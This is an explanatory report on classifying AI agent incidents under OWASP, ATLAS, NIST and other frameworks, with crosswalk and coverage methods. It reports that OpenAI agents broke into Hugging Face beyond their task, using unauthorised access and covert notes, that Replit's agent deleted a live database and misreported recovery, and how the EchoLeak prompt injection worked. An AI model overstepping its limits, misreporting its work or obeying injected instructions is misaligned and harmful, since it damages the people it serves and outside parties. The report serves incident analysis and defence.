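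Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It later updated some of the alignment tests too, so a company that relies on a system card in its risk assessment should record the date of the version it read.

The card also doesn't cover the manufacturer's system, because OpenAI didn't test that system's instructions, saved notes on suppliers or pair of agents. The two agents may share a weakness, so the 99.79 percent figure doesn't show how often the approving agent would resist an attack that had already deceived the purchasing agent.

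OpenAI monitors Astra for misalignment whenever outside customers use it with tools. That could help the manufacturer, but only if it learns of an alert in time. Before letting the agents make payments, the manufacturer should ask whether and how quickly OpenAI would notify it, and whether OpenAI would stop the agents or leave that to the manufacturer.

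## Classifying one incident under several lists

If OpenAI alerted the manufacturer to a problem with one of its agents, someone at the company would have to decide what kind of incident it was. Looking it up in OWASP's list, ATLAS, NIST's definition of a control incident and OpenAI's framework could produce four different answers, or none. It is easier to establish what happened before looking for a label.

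### Four questions before any label

1. *Who or what caused the harm?* This means whoever directed the harmful act, not whoever switched the system on. The answer may be an outsider, an employee, the agent itself or a mixture.
2. *By what method?* Examples are hidden text in an email, a stolen password, or an ordinary tool call that nobody asked for.
3. *Through which weakness?* This is the feature of the system that let the method work, such as a permission the agent didn't need.
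4. *With what consequence?* The record should separate what was lost from what could have been lost.

Each answer needs a date and supporting evidence, and "not yet known" is an acceptable answer. For the misdirected $9,400, the manufacturer could answer the last two questions in an afternoon, since it already knows that the payment system accepts any account an agent proposes. The first two might take weeks, but the manufacturer can fix the payment system in the meantime.

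The next step is to look for an entry in each list, though the lists cover different aspects of an incident. ATLAS techniques describe how an adversary carries out an attack. NIST's definition depends mainly on whether an adversary directed the action, and excludes it if so. A laboratory's framework is about the worst a model could do, so an incident matters there mostly as evidence of the model's abilities. OWASP's list mixes several kinds of entry: Goal Hijack (ASI01) describes what an attacker does, Privilege Abuse (ASI03) points to a weakness, Cascading Failures (ASI08) describes how harm spreads, and Rogue Agents (ASI10) describes a kind of behaviour.

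The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks, is useful for checking the first answer. Its causal scheme classifies harm by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Harm counts as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Each of the three parts has an "other" option for unclear cases.

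The scheme doesn't presuppose an attacker. A security team that starts from a catalogue of attacks will tend to look for an attacker, so it should fill in the scheme's three parts before opening the catalogue. If the team classifies the incident as "AI, unintentional" and then picks a catalogue entry that requires an attacker, either the classification or the choice of entry is wrong.

### Three incidents

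EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer questions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs found it. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak private data. According to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, the researchers added headings to the email on topics employees might ask about, such as leave of absence, to make Copilot more likely to retrieve it.

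EchoLeak's method and the weakness it used are clear, but the attacker was hypothetical. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none", based on an assessment three days after publication. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstrated vulnerability, but the classification below assumes that someone had used it.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it online. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when it had instructions not to change anything. It then wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

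Nobody attacked the agent, so the cause was the AI. Its intent is harder to establish. Lemkin published the agent's explanations of what it had done, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake even when the explanation is false. The false statement about the rollback could have been concealment or another error, so "other" is the safest entry for intent.

The third incident is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, although they were supposed to work separately. Some also found a way to access the internet.

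In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with many of the usual safeguards turned off. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, 93 percent were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions on other companies' systems. Over several days, they broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data.

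Most of the agents already had the correct answer by then, but they continued because they believed the automated grader also checked how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

No person directed the attack. One agent called it "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and continued anyway, while others read the notes and declined to take part. Under MIT's definition, some agents acted intentionally, although nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack to happen. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the breach occurred before deployment, yet it harmed an outside company. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, played a smaller part.

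### The incidents under each list

OWASP itself assigned EchoLeak to ASI01 and Replit to ASI10. The other entries in this table are judgements based on the published definitions.

| | EchoLeak | Replit | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal scheme | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, intent unclear, after deployment | AI, intentional, before deployment for the main model |
| OWASP agentic list | ASI01; arguably ASI03 | ASI10; arguably ASI02 | ASI10; also ASI03 and ASI05 |
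| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration | No entry, because there was no adversary | Tactics such as Lateral Movement describe the steps, but no person or group was the adversary |
| NIST control incident | No, because an adversary directed the agent | Yes, if the code freeze counts as an operator's policy | Yes |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | No entry | No entry | Evidence about cyber capability; also the research category on undermining safeguards |

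NIST published its definition after all three incidents, so the table applies it in retrospect. The Replit entry depends on treating Lemkin as the operator and the deletion as "significant". Both seem reasonable, since Lemkin had set the limit and the agent deleted live data.

The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply to one part of the Hugging Face breach. When one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The instruction came from another agent, which was neither its operator nor obviously an "adversarial source". The breach as a whole still counts as uninstructed, because no operator or outside attacker started it, but an investigator who looked only at the hesitant agent might conclude otherwise.

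OpenAI (2026) said in July that it would review the incident under the Preparedness Framework but did not name a category. The harm was far below the framework's minimum for severe harm, but the breach still matters under the framework because a model that can do this might be able to do much worse.

### One event with several entries

The table lists the Hugging Face incident under three OWASP entries, and each has some basis. The agents acted outside their task (ASI10), used credentials that didn't belong to them (ASI03) and ran code on machines they had no permission to use (ASI05). ASI10 describes the agents' behaviour and the other two describe the means they used, so choosing one doesn't rule out the others.

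EchoLeak has even more names. Ravia presents it as an example of a new technique, "LLM Scope Violation", in which an outsider's text makes a model use private information from elsewhere in its context. Willison replied that the pattern wasn't new and didn't need its own term, because prompt injection has always had this problem. His objection seems right if the term refers to a technique. The term would be more useful as a name for the weakness, which is that Copilot processed a stranger's email together with confidential documents.

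Even official databases classified the flaw differently. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, put it under command injection (CWE-77) with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The record at GCVE now uses the broader injection category (CWE-74). Both codes come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws. A company searching its records for only one code could miss similar cases filed under the other.

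An event's label can also change as investigators learn more. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Four days later, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident database, named an AI agent as the cause, when it was still possible that a criminal had used the agent as a tool.

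On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". By late August, it was describing the agents' actions as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot". The accounts of method and consequence had become more detailed, but the stated cause had changed from an unknown party to the models. An investigator applying NIST's definition on 16 July could not have said whether this was a control incident.

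### One word with several meanings

The word "rogue" causes the most trouble. In OWASP's launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it for agents, such as Replit's, that are misaligned, conceal what they do or direct themselves, so an agent can be rogue without an attacker.

Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines ASI10 in two ways. Its overview refers to "compromised or malicious agents", while its page on ASI10 also includes agents "misaligned through cumulative errors". The second definition is much wider, because an agent can accumulate errors without anyone attacking it.

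Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*, published in the same week as OWASP's list, defines rogue agents as "compromised AI agents" that show misalignment or act on their own against their original purpose. Read literally, the word "compromised" excludes the Replit incident, which is OWASP's own example. Tenable employs Keren Katz, who co-led the OWASP list and co-wrote the launch post, so the narrower wording is unlikely to reflect a disagreement about what the term means. Someone probably shortened the definition without noticing the exclusion.

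Journalists have since applied the word "rogue" to NIST's control incidents, as Townsend (2026) does in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. The official definition of these incidents excludes actions that an attacker directed, so this usage is nearly the opposite of Tenable's. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) uses the word even more loosely and includes recovery from agents' mistakes.

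The table shows which of the three incidents would involve a "rogue agent" under four of these meanings.

| Meaning | EchoLeak | Replit | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's launch post: misaligned, concealing or self-directed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Palo Alto Networks' page on ASI10: compromised or misaligned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tenable: compromised, and misaligned or self-directed | Possibly | No | No |
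| SecurityWeek's headline: involved in a control incident | No | Yes | Yes |

A vendor could therefore truthfully tell a buyer that its product "detects rogue agents" even if the product would have caught neither Replit's agent nor OpenAI's. It is better for the buyer to describe an incident and ask what the product would have done. The Replit incident is a good one to use because no attacker was involved.

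The word "control" has a similar problem. A control incident, as NIST uses the term, only requires an agent to compromise one of its operator's safeguards in a significant way. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. OpenAI was able to stop the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so the breach was a control incident but only a warning about loss of control in Gruetzemacher's sense. A reader who treats the two terms as equivalent will think one of these classifications misjudges how serious the incident was.

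### An event with no entry

The Replit incident, in which an agent deleted a database it could already edit, has no entry in ATLAS because the technique for destroying data through an agent's tools covers only attacks by an adversary. OpenAI's framework doesn't cover the incident either, because the harm was small and the agent needed no dangerous ability to cause it.

The older US definition of a cybersecurity incident is less clear. Its first half, on acting "without lawful authority", supports Anthropic and Microsoft's complaint that the definition doesn't fit an authorised agent. But the second half, which NIST reprints in its October guidance, covers violations of security policies, security procedures and acceptable use policies. An agent's violation of a code freeze may therefore count as an incident if the company wrote the freeze into one of those, but probably not if the freeze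 existed only as an instruction in a chat window.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed extending ATLAS and creating a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Neither would necessarily cover the Replit incident. A vulnerability database records flaws in products, and an ATLAS extension would cover the incident only if MITRE accepted events without an adversary.

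The manufacturer can fill the gap in its own records by adding a category such as "unrequested action, no attacker found". The word "found" matters because failing to find an attacker doesn't prove there wasn't one.

### What the label changes

The label affects what a company does next. If the manufacturer files the $9,400 payment under Goal Hijack, it will probably add a filter for supplier emails. If it chose Privilege Abuse, it would restrict what the agents can do, and if it chose Rogue Agents, it might suspend them and ask OpenAI to investigate the model. Palo Alto Networks' guide similarly recommends inspecting inputs for ASI01, tightening permissions for ASI03 and isolating the agent for ASI10.

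The guide's advice on ASI10 also shows how an ambiguous category can lead to the wrong defence. Two of its four measures are to stop agents from contacting an attacker's server and from sending out sensitive data, which would help against a hijacked agent. Replit's agent did neither, so only the other two, watching for unusual behaviour and cutting off access, would have been relevant.

OpenAI's experience before the breach is the best evidence that the first label matters. On 4 July, the agents caused an outage in the shared internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and its security team blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. These steps are a normal response to a break-in, but they didn't change the agents' training or their impossible tasks. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service,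 the agents regained internet access and set up a new message board, and the breach of Hugging Face began within the week.

A team at OpenAI had noticed agents using the first message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't understand its significance. A better label would have prompted them to ask why the agents were behaving this way before restarting the tests, but it would not have guaranteed a better outcome, because they lacked the information needed to choose that label.

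When OpenAI investigated the models, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run and that the training had reinforced them. It is now developing training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions. A purely technical investigation of the stolen credentials would not have led to either change.

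The manufacturer can't examine the model's training, but it can run a simple test before choosing a label. In a copy of the system that can't send money, it could remove the suspicious email and any notes based on it, then replay the invoice 20 times. A single replay would show little, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent never proposes the wrong account without the email and notes, but often does when they are restored, the email is the likely cause. If it still invents an account in some runs without them, an email filter won't solve the problem.

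A company should use the label to decide what to do first, but not to rule out other defenses. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The tendency came from the models, but changing their surroundings still reduced it. Replit's remedy of separating the databases also changed the surroundings, and it would work whatever the agent's reason for deleting the data.

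### When overlap is useful

Arguably, this inconsistency doesn't matter much, because the lists serve different readers. In July, Hugging Face needed to remove an intruder, replace stolen credentials and find out what data it had lost. Axios reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Describing the attack as a sequence of steps was useful for that work, even if no person was behind it. OpenAI needed to know why its models had carried out the attack. "Intrusion" was a good label for Hugging Face's investigation and "misalignment" for OpenAI's, and requiring both companies to use the same label would have made at least one investigation worse.

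Overlap within a single list can also help. A developer who worries about permissions might find the Hugging Face breach under ASI03, while a colleague who worries about unrequested behaviour might find it under ASI10. If the breach were listed under only one entry, one of the developers could miss it.

The reply is convincing when people use the entries to find information, but weaker when they use them to count incidents. If an insurer added up a year's incidents by OWASP entry, the Hugging Face breach could appear three times and make agent failures look more common than they were. Counting each incident once, by its cause, and recording the OWASP entries as additional tags would avoid this.

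The reply also doesn't excuse an ambiguous word or a missing entry. Two readers can benefit from different labels only if each knows what the label means, and readers often don't know what "rogue agent" means. A missing entry can also lead an organisation to the wrong guidance or to none. Raunak and Cihon describe separate streams of work at NIST for attacks on AI and for misuse and malfunction, so a company that gets the first of the four questions wrong may follow guidance written for a different problem.

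## Building and checking a crosswalk

A company that classifies every incident under several frameworks has to repeat the same judgements each time. A crosswalk can save much of that work because someone matches the entries of two frameworks once and everyone else looks up the result. How far they can trust the result depends on what each match means and who checked it.

### What a mapping can mean

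Many mappings show only that two entries are related. NIST's guide to the subject, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), points out that the entries might be equivalent, one might be a component or prerequisite of the other, or they might merely overlap. NIST calls a mapping that doesn't specify the relationship a "concept crosswalk", though most people use "crosswalk" for any kind of mapping.

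A more informative style uses five relations from set theory.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | "Pay only accounts in the vendor database" and "Never pay an account missing from the vendor database" |
| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | ATLAS's indirect prompt injection and its broader technique, LLM Prompt Injection |
| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | The same two techniques in reverse order |
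| Intersects with | A and B overlap, but each has content the other lacks | OWASP's Rogue Agents (ASI10) and NIST's control incident |
| No relationship | A and B share nothing | ATLAS's Technical Blogs and OWASP's Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) |

Each relation also needs a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the wording), semantic (comparing the meaning) or functional (comparing the results of carrying out the two entries). The choice of rationale can change the relation. Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical NIST requirements, one referring to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

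NIST's *Relationship* defines the relation in its glossary as what the mapping's developer "asserts". The relation is an expert's judgement, and another may disagree.

Set relations suit entries of the same kind, such as controls from two lists. They work badly between a risk and a control because, for example, a permission limit is not part of a fraudulent payment. For such cases NIST has "supportive" relations, in which one entry helps to achieve another. The supporting entry can be one possible way of achieving the other, a necessary part of it, or something that has to come first. To use these relations for a risk, the mapper has to restate it as an outcome to achieve, such as "no money goes to an account missing from the vendor database". An automatic account lookup is one possible way to achieve this outcome, since an employee could check the account instead. An example of the third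 kind of support is logging approvals, which has to happen before anyone can review the log.

### Why overlaps can't be chained

Joining a crosswalk from ATLAS to OWASP with another from OWASP to NIST does not always produce a correct crosswalk from ATLAS to NIST. Four events at the manufacturer show why.

| Event | ATLAS: indirect prompt injection | OWASP: ASI10 | NIST: control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
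| Hidden text in an email supplies a wrong account, and the purchasing agent otherwise works normally | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden text makes the agent divert payments for weeks and conceal them | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent splits a $36,000 invoice on its own initiative to avoid review | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent fills in an unverified account by mistake | No | No | Yes, if the action is significant |

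Indirect prompt injection overlaps with ASI10 because of the second event, and ASI10 overlaps with control incidents because of the third. But no event in the table is both an indirect prompt injection and a control incident, since NIST excludes actions that an adversary directed. A mixed case, in which an agent goes beyond the attacker's instructions, might be both, but the two mappings can't establish that. Software that joined the mappings automatically would send someone investigating a malicious email to guidance for agents that nobody had attacked.

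Some chains do work, provided that both mappings use the same rationale and the same meaning for the middle entry.

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | A has the same relation to C as B does |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Subset | No relationship | A and C share nothing |
| Intersects | Subset | A and C share something |
| Subset | Intersects | Nothing certain |
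| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing certain |

Supportive relations need the same caution. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. They also say that software can convert most set relations into supportive ones, but not "intersects with", which records that two items overlap but not how. An expert has to re-examine those pairs.

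### OWASP's crosswalk to 25 frameworks

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and NIST and ISO standards. OWASP suggests that organisations use it to find relevant controls and assess gaps in their coverage.

There are 51 × 25 = 1,275 possible pairs of a vulnerability and a framework. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each, a single review would take about 319 hours, or eight working weeks. Two independent reviewers would need 638 hours combined. If they disagreed about a fifth of the pairs and discussed each for half an hour, that would add 255 hours of combined time, for a total of about 22 working weeks.

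The 15-minute figure is a guess, and probably low, because one pair can involve several controls. Few people know enough about both European law and the security of industrial machinery to review every framework competently. The work also has to be repeated, because MITRE updates ATLAS every month. Rechecking all 51 vulnerabilities against a new release would take another 13 hours at the same rate.

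*GenAI Security Crosswalk*, project leader Guilherme Junior's guide to the earlier version 2.0.0, describes 41 entries from three lists: OWASP's LLM list, its agentic list and a list of 21 data-security risks. The package description mentions 17 frameworks, the main text mentions 20, and the summary of source lists gives 23 for both the LLM and the agentic list. Some of the difference comes from counting extra files, such as one on software flaws, but anyone who cites the crosswalk should give the version and say what they are counting.

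Automatic checks in that version look for missing sections, wrong totals and broken links. These are useful in a project with 67 mapping files, but they can't detect a vulnerability matched to the wrong control. OWASP's announcement of the September version doesn't give the number of mappings that a second expert has reviewed. A company that relies on a row should look for a named reviewer and a date, and treat the row as a draft if it finds neither.

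The guide also has a table of 20 frameworks against three source lists, with a tick in all 60 cells. A tick seems to mean only that a mapping exists, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the framework deals with every risk on the list.

### Where ASI10 leads

According to Guilherme Junior, every file in the crosswalk lists which controls in a framework "address" a given vulnerability. "Address" could mean that a control prevents the harm, reveals it, limits it or helps someone investigate afterwards. The difference is especially important for ASI10, where Sotiropoulos and colleagues include agents that conceal what they do.

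For the agentic list, the guide highlights controls on identity, access and human oversight, as well as kill switches. Suppose the manufacturer applied all of them, and its two agents, without any attacker, began to overpay a genuine supplier by 3 percent every month.

| Kind of control | Would it prevent the overpayment? | Would it reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and credentials | No, because both agents use their own credentials | No, though the log would show which agent acted |
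| Limits on tools and spending | No, but they cap the loss | Only if the extra 3 percent exceeds a limit |
| Human oversight | Only if someone compares the invoice with the agreed price before payment | Possibly, if someone makes the comparison later |
| Kill switch | Only after someone suspects a problem | No |

These controls would limit the damage much better than they would detect it. A company that implemented everything in the table could still overpay for years if no person or ordinary program checked the agreed price.

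Tests might close part of this gap. The guide lists 50 structured test cases to run before deployment, spread across the ten agentic entries. These are more specific than OWASP's general advice to red-team for rogue behaviour. The manufacturer needs to know whether the ASI10 cases include an agent that nobody has attacked.

The project also has automated tests. Guilherme Junior counts 25 but matches only some to named entries, of which the agentic ones are ASI01, ASI05 and ASI06. One suite sets a threshold for each stage of an attack, presumably the highest acceptable success rate, such as 0 percent for planting something that persists in memory and 10 percent for evading detection. These thresholds give a developer a clear pass or fail, but only for attacks, so an agent could pass every stage and still overcharge its employer unprompted.

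A better crosswalk would replace "addresses" with separate columns for preventing, detecting and limiting the harm. It could also state what it leaves out, as FINOS's *Gen AI* does. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a catalogue of controls for generative AI and matches some of them to detection rules. It calls this mapping "one-way and lossy" because the rules come close to a control's intent but aren't equivalent to the control. Readers then know that a matching rule doesn't prove the control is in place.

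### The gaps OWASP found in AIUC-1

A smaller crosswalk from May 2026 is more explicit about what doesn't match. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps OWASP's list of ten agentic risks to AIUC-1, an audit standard for AI agents. Readers can look up which risks a requirement helps with, or which requirements help with a given risk.

OWASP also identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. It names five of them in its summary:

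- agent identity
- containment while an agent is running
- monitoring of the system's architecture
- attestation for the supply chain, meaning evidence of where components came from
- controls on schemas, the fixed formats for data

Several of these would matter to the manufacturer. For example, containment determines how much money can leave before someone stops the agents, and a strict schema could enforce the rule that a proposal contains no bank account.

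Guilherme Junior's table has a tick for AIUC-1 against the agentic list, as it does for every other framework, but doesn't show these gaps. The May crosswalk is more useful to an auditor because it names each gap, so the auditor can ask the supplier about it.

These gaps were in AIUC-1 as it stood in May, and its publisher may have filled some of them since. An auditor should check the current requirements before telling a supplier that the standard doesn't cover a subject.

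### Testing a match with real attacks

Researchers can check how well two frameworks match by comparing their definitions or by trying to classify a collection of incidents. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, took the second approach with 52 ATLAS case studies and OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers sort material into categories taken from an existing framework.

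They found "substantial but uneven" alignment, and three kinds of gap:

- Some OWASP categories were underrepresented among the ATLAS cases.
- Some vulnerabilities were specific to one modality, meaning a type of input or output such as images or speech.
- OWASP's list did not capture what adversaries do to prepare an attack.

The theft of $9,400 traced earlier with ATLAS shows the last gap. The attacker first read the manufacturer's blog and opened an email account. OWASP's list has no natural place for these steps because it describes risks to a system, and nothing had happened to the system yet. This isn't necessarily a defect, since a developer can do little about a stranger who opens an email account.

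The first gap is harder to interpret because ATLAS collects attacks. A category such as Misinformation, which often involves no attacker, will tend to have few cases there even if it is common. A low count in ATLAS is therefore weak evidence that a risk is unimportant. The modality gap might affect the manufacturer if suppliers send invoices as scanned images, because a filter that reads only text would miss any instructions in them.

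Ogbanufe and Agrawal's abstract doesn't include the number of cases in each category or a measure of how often coders agreed, so "substantial" could cover a wide range of results. Because they used OWASP's LLM list, their findings don't show how well ATLAS matches the newer agentic list. Repeating the study with that list would be worthwhile, especially for ASI07 and ASI08, for which OWASP named no real cases at launch.

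### A small crosswalk for the manufacturer

The manufacturer could start with one framework rather than 25. Comparing OWASP's ten agentic entries with, say, 12 of its own safeguards means checking 120 pairs.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend writing down the purpose of a mapping before starting, including who will use it, what kinds of entry it connects and how complete it should be. For the manufacturer, the purpose might be: "Finance and IT staff need to know which of our safeguards prevent or detect each OWASP risk." Given that purpose, staff can leave out safeguards that are only remotely connected with a risk. Scarfone and colleagues also advise capturing only the strongest direct relationships in most cases.

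The level of detail in each safeguard's description also matters. A row for "access control" would be nearly useless because it would match almost every risk. A more specific safeguard, such as "The payment system rejects an approval that carries the purchasing agent's credential," clearly helps with ASI03, and a tester can check it. Going through the pairs again from safeguards to risks may reveal relationships that the mapper missed the first time.

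The mapper should write a reason beside every match and show a sample to other experts before doing the rest. Disagreement at this stage may reveal a vague definition, which is much easier to fix after 40 pairs than after 120.

### Two raters and one statistic

Medical coders have long matched one terminology to another, and their practice is stricter than anything OWASP describes for its crosswalk. *Validation and review*, a guide from SNOMED International, which maintains a widely used clinical vocabulary, describes one method in which two or more people map each code independently and then compare results. Their mappings agree only if they chose the same targets and the same type of relationship. They settle differences in a workshop or ask an adjudicator to decide. SNOMED International also prefers reviewers who did not help write the map.

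The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters gave the same answer. This can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Most of the manufacturer's 120 pairs will have no relationship, so two raters who wrote "no" nearly every time would often agree, even without thinking about the question.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

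A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two employees each rate 40 pairs.

| | Rater B: related | Rater B: not related |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: related | 2 | 3 |
| Rater A: not related | 3 | 32 |

They agree on 34 of the 40 pairs, or 85 percent. Each rater answered "related" 5 times (12.5 percent) and "not related" 35 times (87.5 percent), so the agreement expected by chance is

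0.125 × 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.875 ≈ 0.781.

Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.781) ÷ (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31, which is poor. It is low because the raters agreed on only two of the eight pairs in the table where at least one of them saw a relationship, and those eight are the rows that staff would use.

If the sample had been about evenly split between related and unrelated pairs, with 17 agreements on each answer and the same six disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.70. A mapper should therefore choose a sample that includes enough likely matches and covers every OWASP entry.

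With forty pairs, the kappa estimates are also very uncertain. Using the usual approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.31 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, and the interval for the balanced sample runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. The first result is a good reason to discuss the disagreements, but it doesn't show that the raters are incompetent.

Basic kappa also treats every disagreement alike, although confusing "equal" with "subset" is usually less serious than confusing "equal" with "no relationship". And two raters can agree because they share a misunderstanding. If both think that "rogue agent" means only a hijacked one, they will match ASI10 to the email filter and still get a high kappa.

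### Mappings drafted by a language model

A language model can fill in a large crosswalk in minutes and give a plausible reason for each row. *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026) tested how far such drafts can be trusted. A model sorted 20 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix into the categories of FAIR-CAM, which groups controls by what they do, such as preventing losses or supporting decisions.

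The overall results looked good. The model agreed with a human expert at a kappa of 0.847 and broke none of 82 rules about which categories can go together. Voicu also reports a kappa of 0.924 for four raters, but three of them were runs of the same model, so that figure partly measures the model's agreement with itself. The 0.847 is the better guide, though it rests on only one expert and 20 controls.

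Voicu then tested the model on eight pairs of control descriptions that shared most of their words but differed in function. In each pair, one control *assessed* a threat and the other *resisted* it. The model distinguished them in only three pairs. When Voicu reworded controls without changing their meaning, the model gave the same classification 79 percent of the time.

In another check, Voicu compared the model's answers with a chain of two published crosswalks. The model and the chain agreed on 7 of 11 controls, for a kappa of 0.463. Voicu attributes the four disagreements to differences in how the crosswalks interpret the same control. The chain may also have contributed, since joining two overlapping mappings can produce a false match. A disagreement therefore identifies a row to examine but doesn't establish which answer is right.

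The mistake with similar descriptions is the most worrying one for anyone mapping ASI10, where it is important to know whether a control prevents misconduct or only reveals it. The manufacturer can run the same kind of test before accepting a model's draft. It could submit "the approving agent reports any account missing from the vendor database" and "the payment system rejects any account missing from the vendor database". The first detects a bad payment and the second prevents one. If the model files both under prevention, an employee should fill in that column by hand.

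## Measuring what a list leaves out

A crosswalk only matches entries that already exist, so it can't reveal a threat that both lists omit. Finding one requires comparing the lists with a separate set of threats. The result is usually reported as coverage, the percentage of those threats for which a framework gives guidance above a stated standard.

### How a coverage figure is made

An evaluator fixes a set of threats, scores the framework on each one, chooses a pass mark and counts:

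coverage = threats at or above the pass mark ÷ all threats in the set.

The choice of threat list alone can change a coverage figure a lot. The guardrail in *SingGuard-NSFA* matches six of the ten entries in OWASP's agentic list (60 percent), eight of the ten in OWASP's 2025 LLM list (80 percent) and eight of the 17 in OWASP's older agentic taxonomy (47 percent).

A coverage figure also depends on how finely the threats are divided. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists 55, several of which overlap substantially. It keeps them separate because two attacks that look alike to a security team can fall under different insurance policies, and it acknowledges that the total partly reflects this choice. When coverage is measured against such a list, a framework gets credit for several threats by addressing what is really one.

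### The 193-threat study

The 193 threats against which Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* fall into nine categories.

| Category | Threats | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-determinism (the same input can lead to different actions) | 34 | Defense Department toolkit, 1.68 |
| Data leakage | 34 | Defense Department toolkit, 1.71 |
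| Trust exploitation, including between agents | 34 | ATLAS, 2.09 |
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP, 2.00 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP, 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP, 2.12 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | ATLAS, 2.06 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 1.83 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, ATLAS and Defense Department toolkit, 2.14 |

A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. Nguyen and colleagues count a threat as covered if it scores at least 2. The next table shows the four leading frameworks, with some counts calculated from the published percentages. ATFAA-SHIELD is a framework for autonomous agents by two researchers at Amazon Web Services.

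| Framework | Threats scoring 2 or 3 | Threats scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic work | 126 (65.3%) | 28 (14.5%) |
| Defense Department toolkit | 120 (62.2%) | 9 (4.7%) |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 120 (62.2%) | 6 (3.1%) |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 (52.8%) | 19 (9.8%) |

ATLAS ranks fourth with a pass mark of 2 but second with a pass mark of 3. OWASP ranks first with either, but its coverage drops from 65 percent of threats to 15 percent at the higher mark, which requires direct and specific guidance. A vendor can therefore praise OWASP with the first figure, while a rival uses the second to criticize it.

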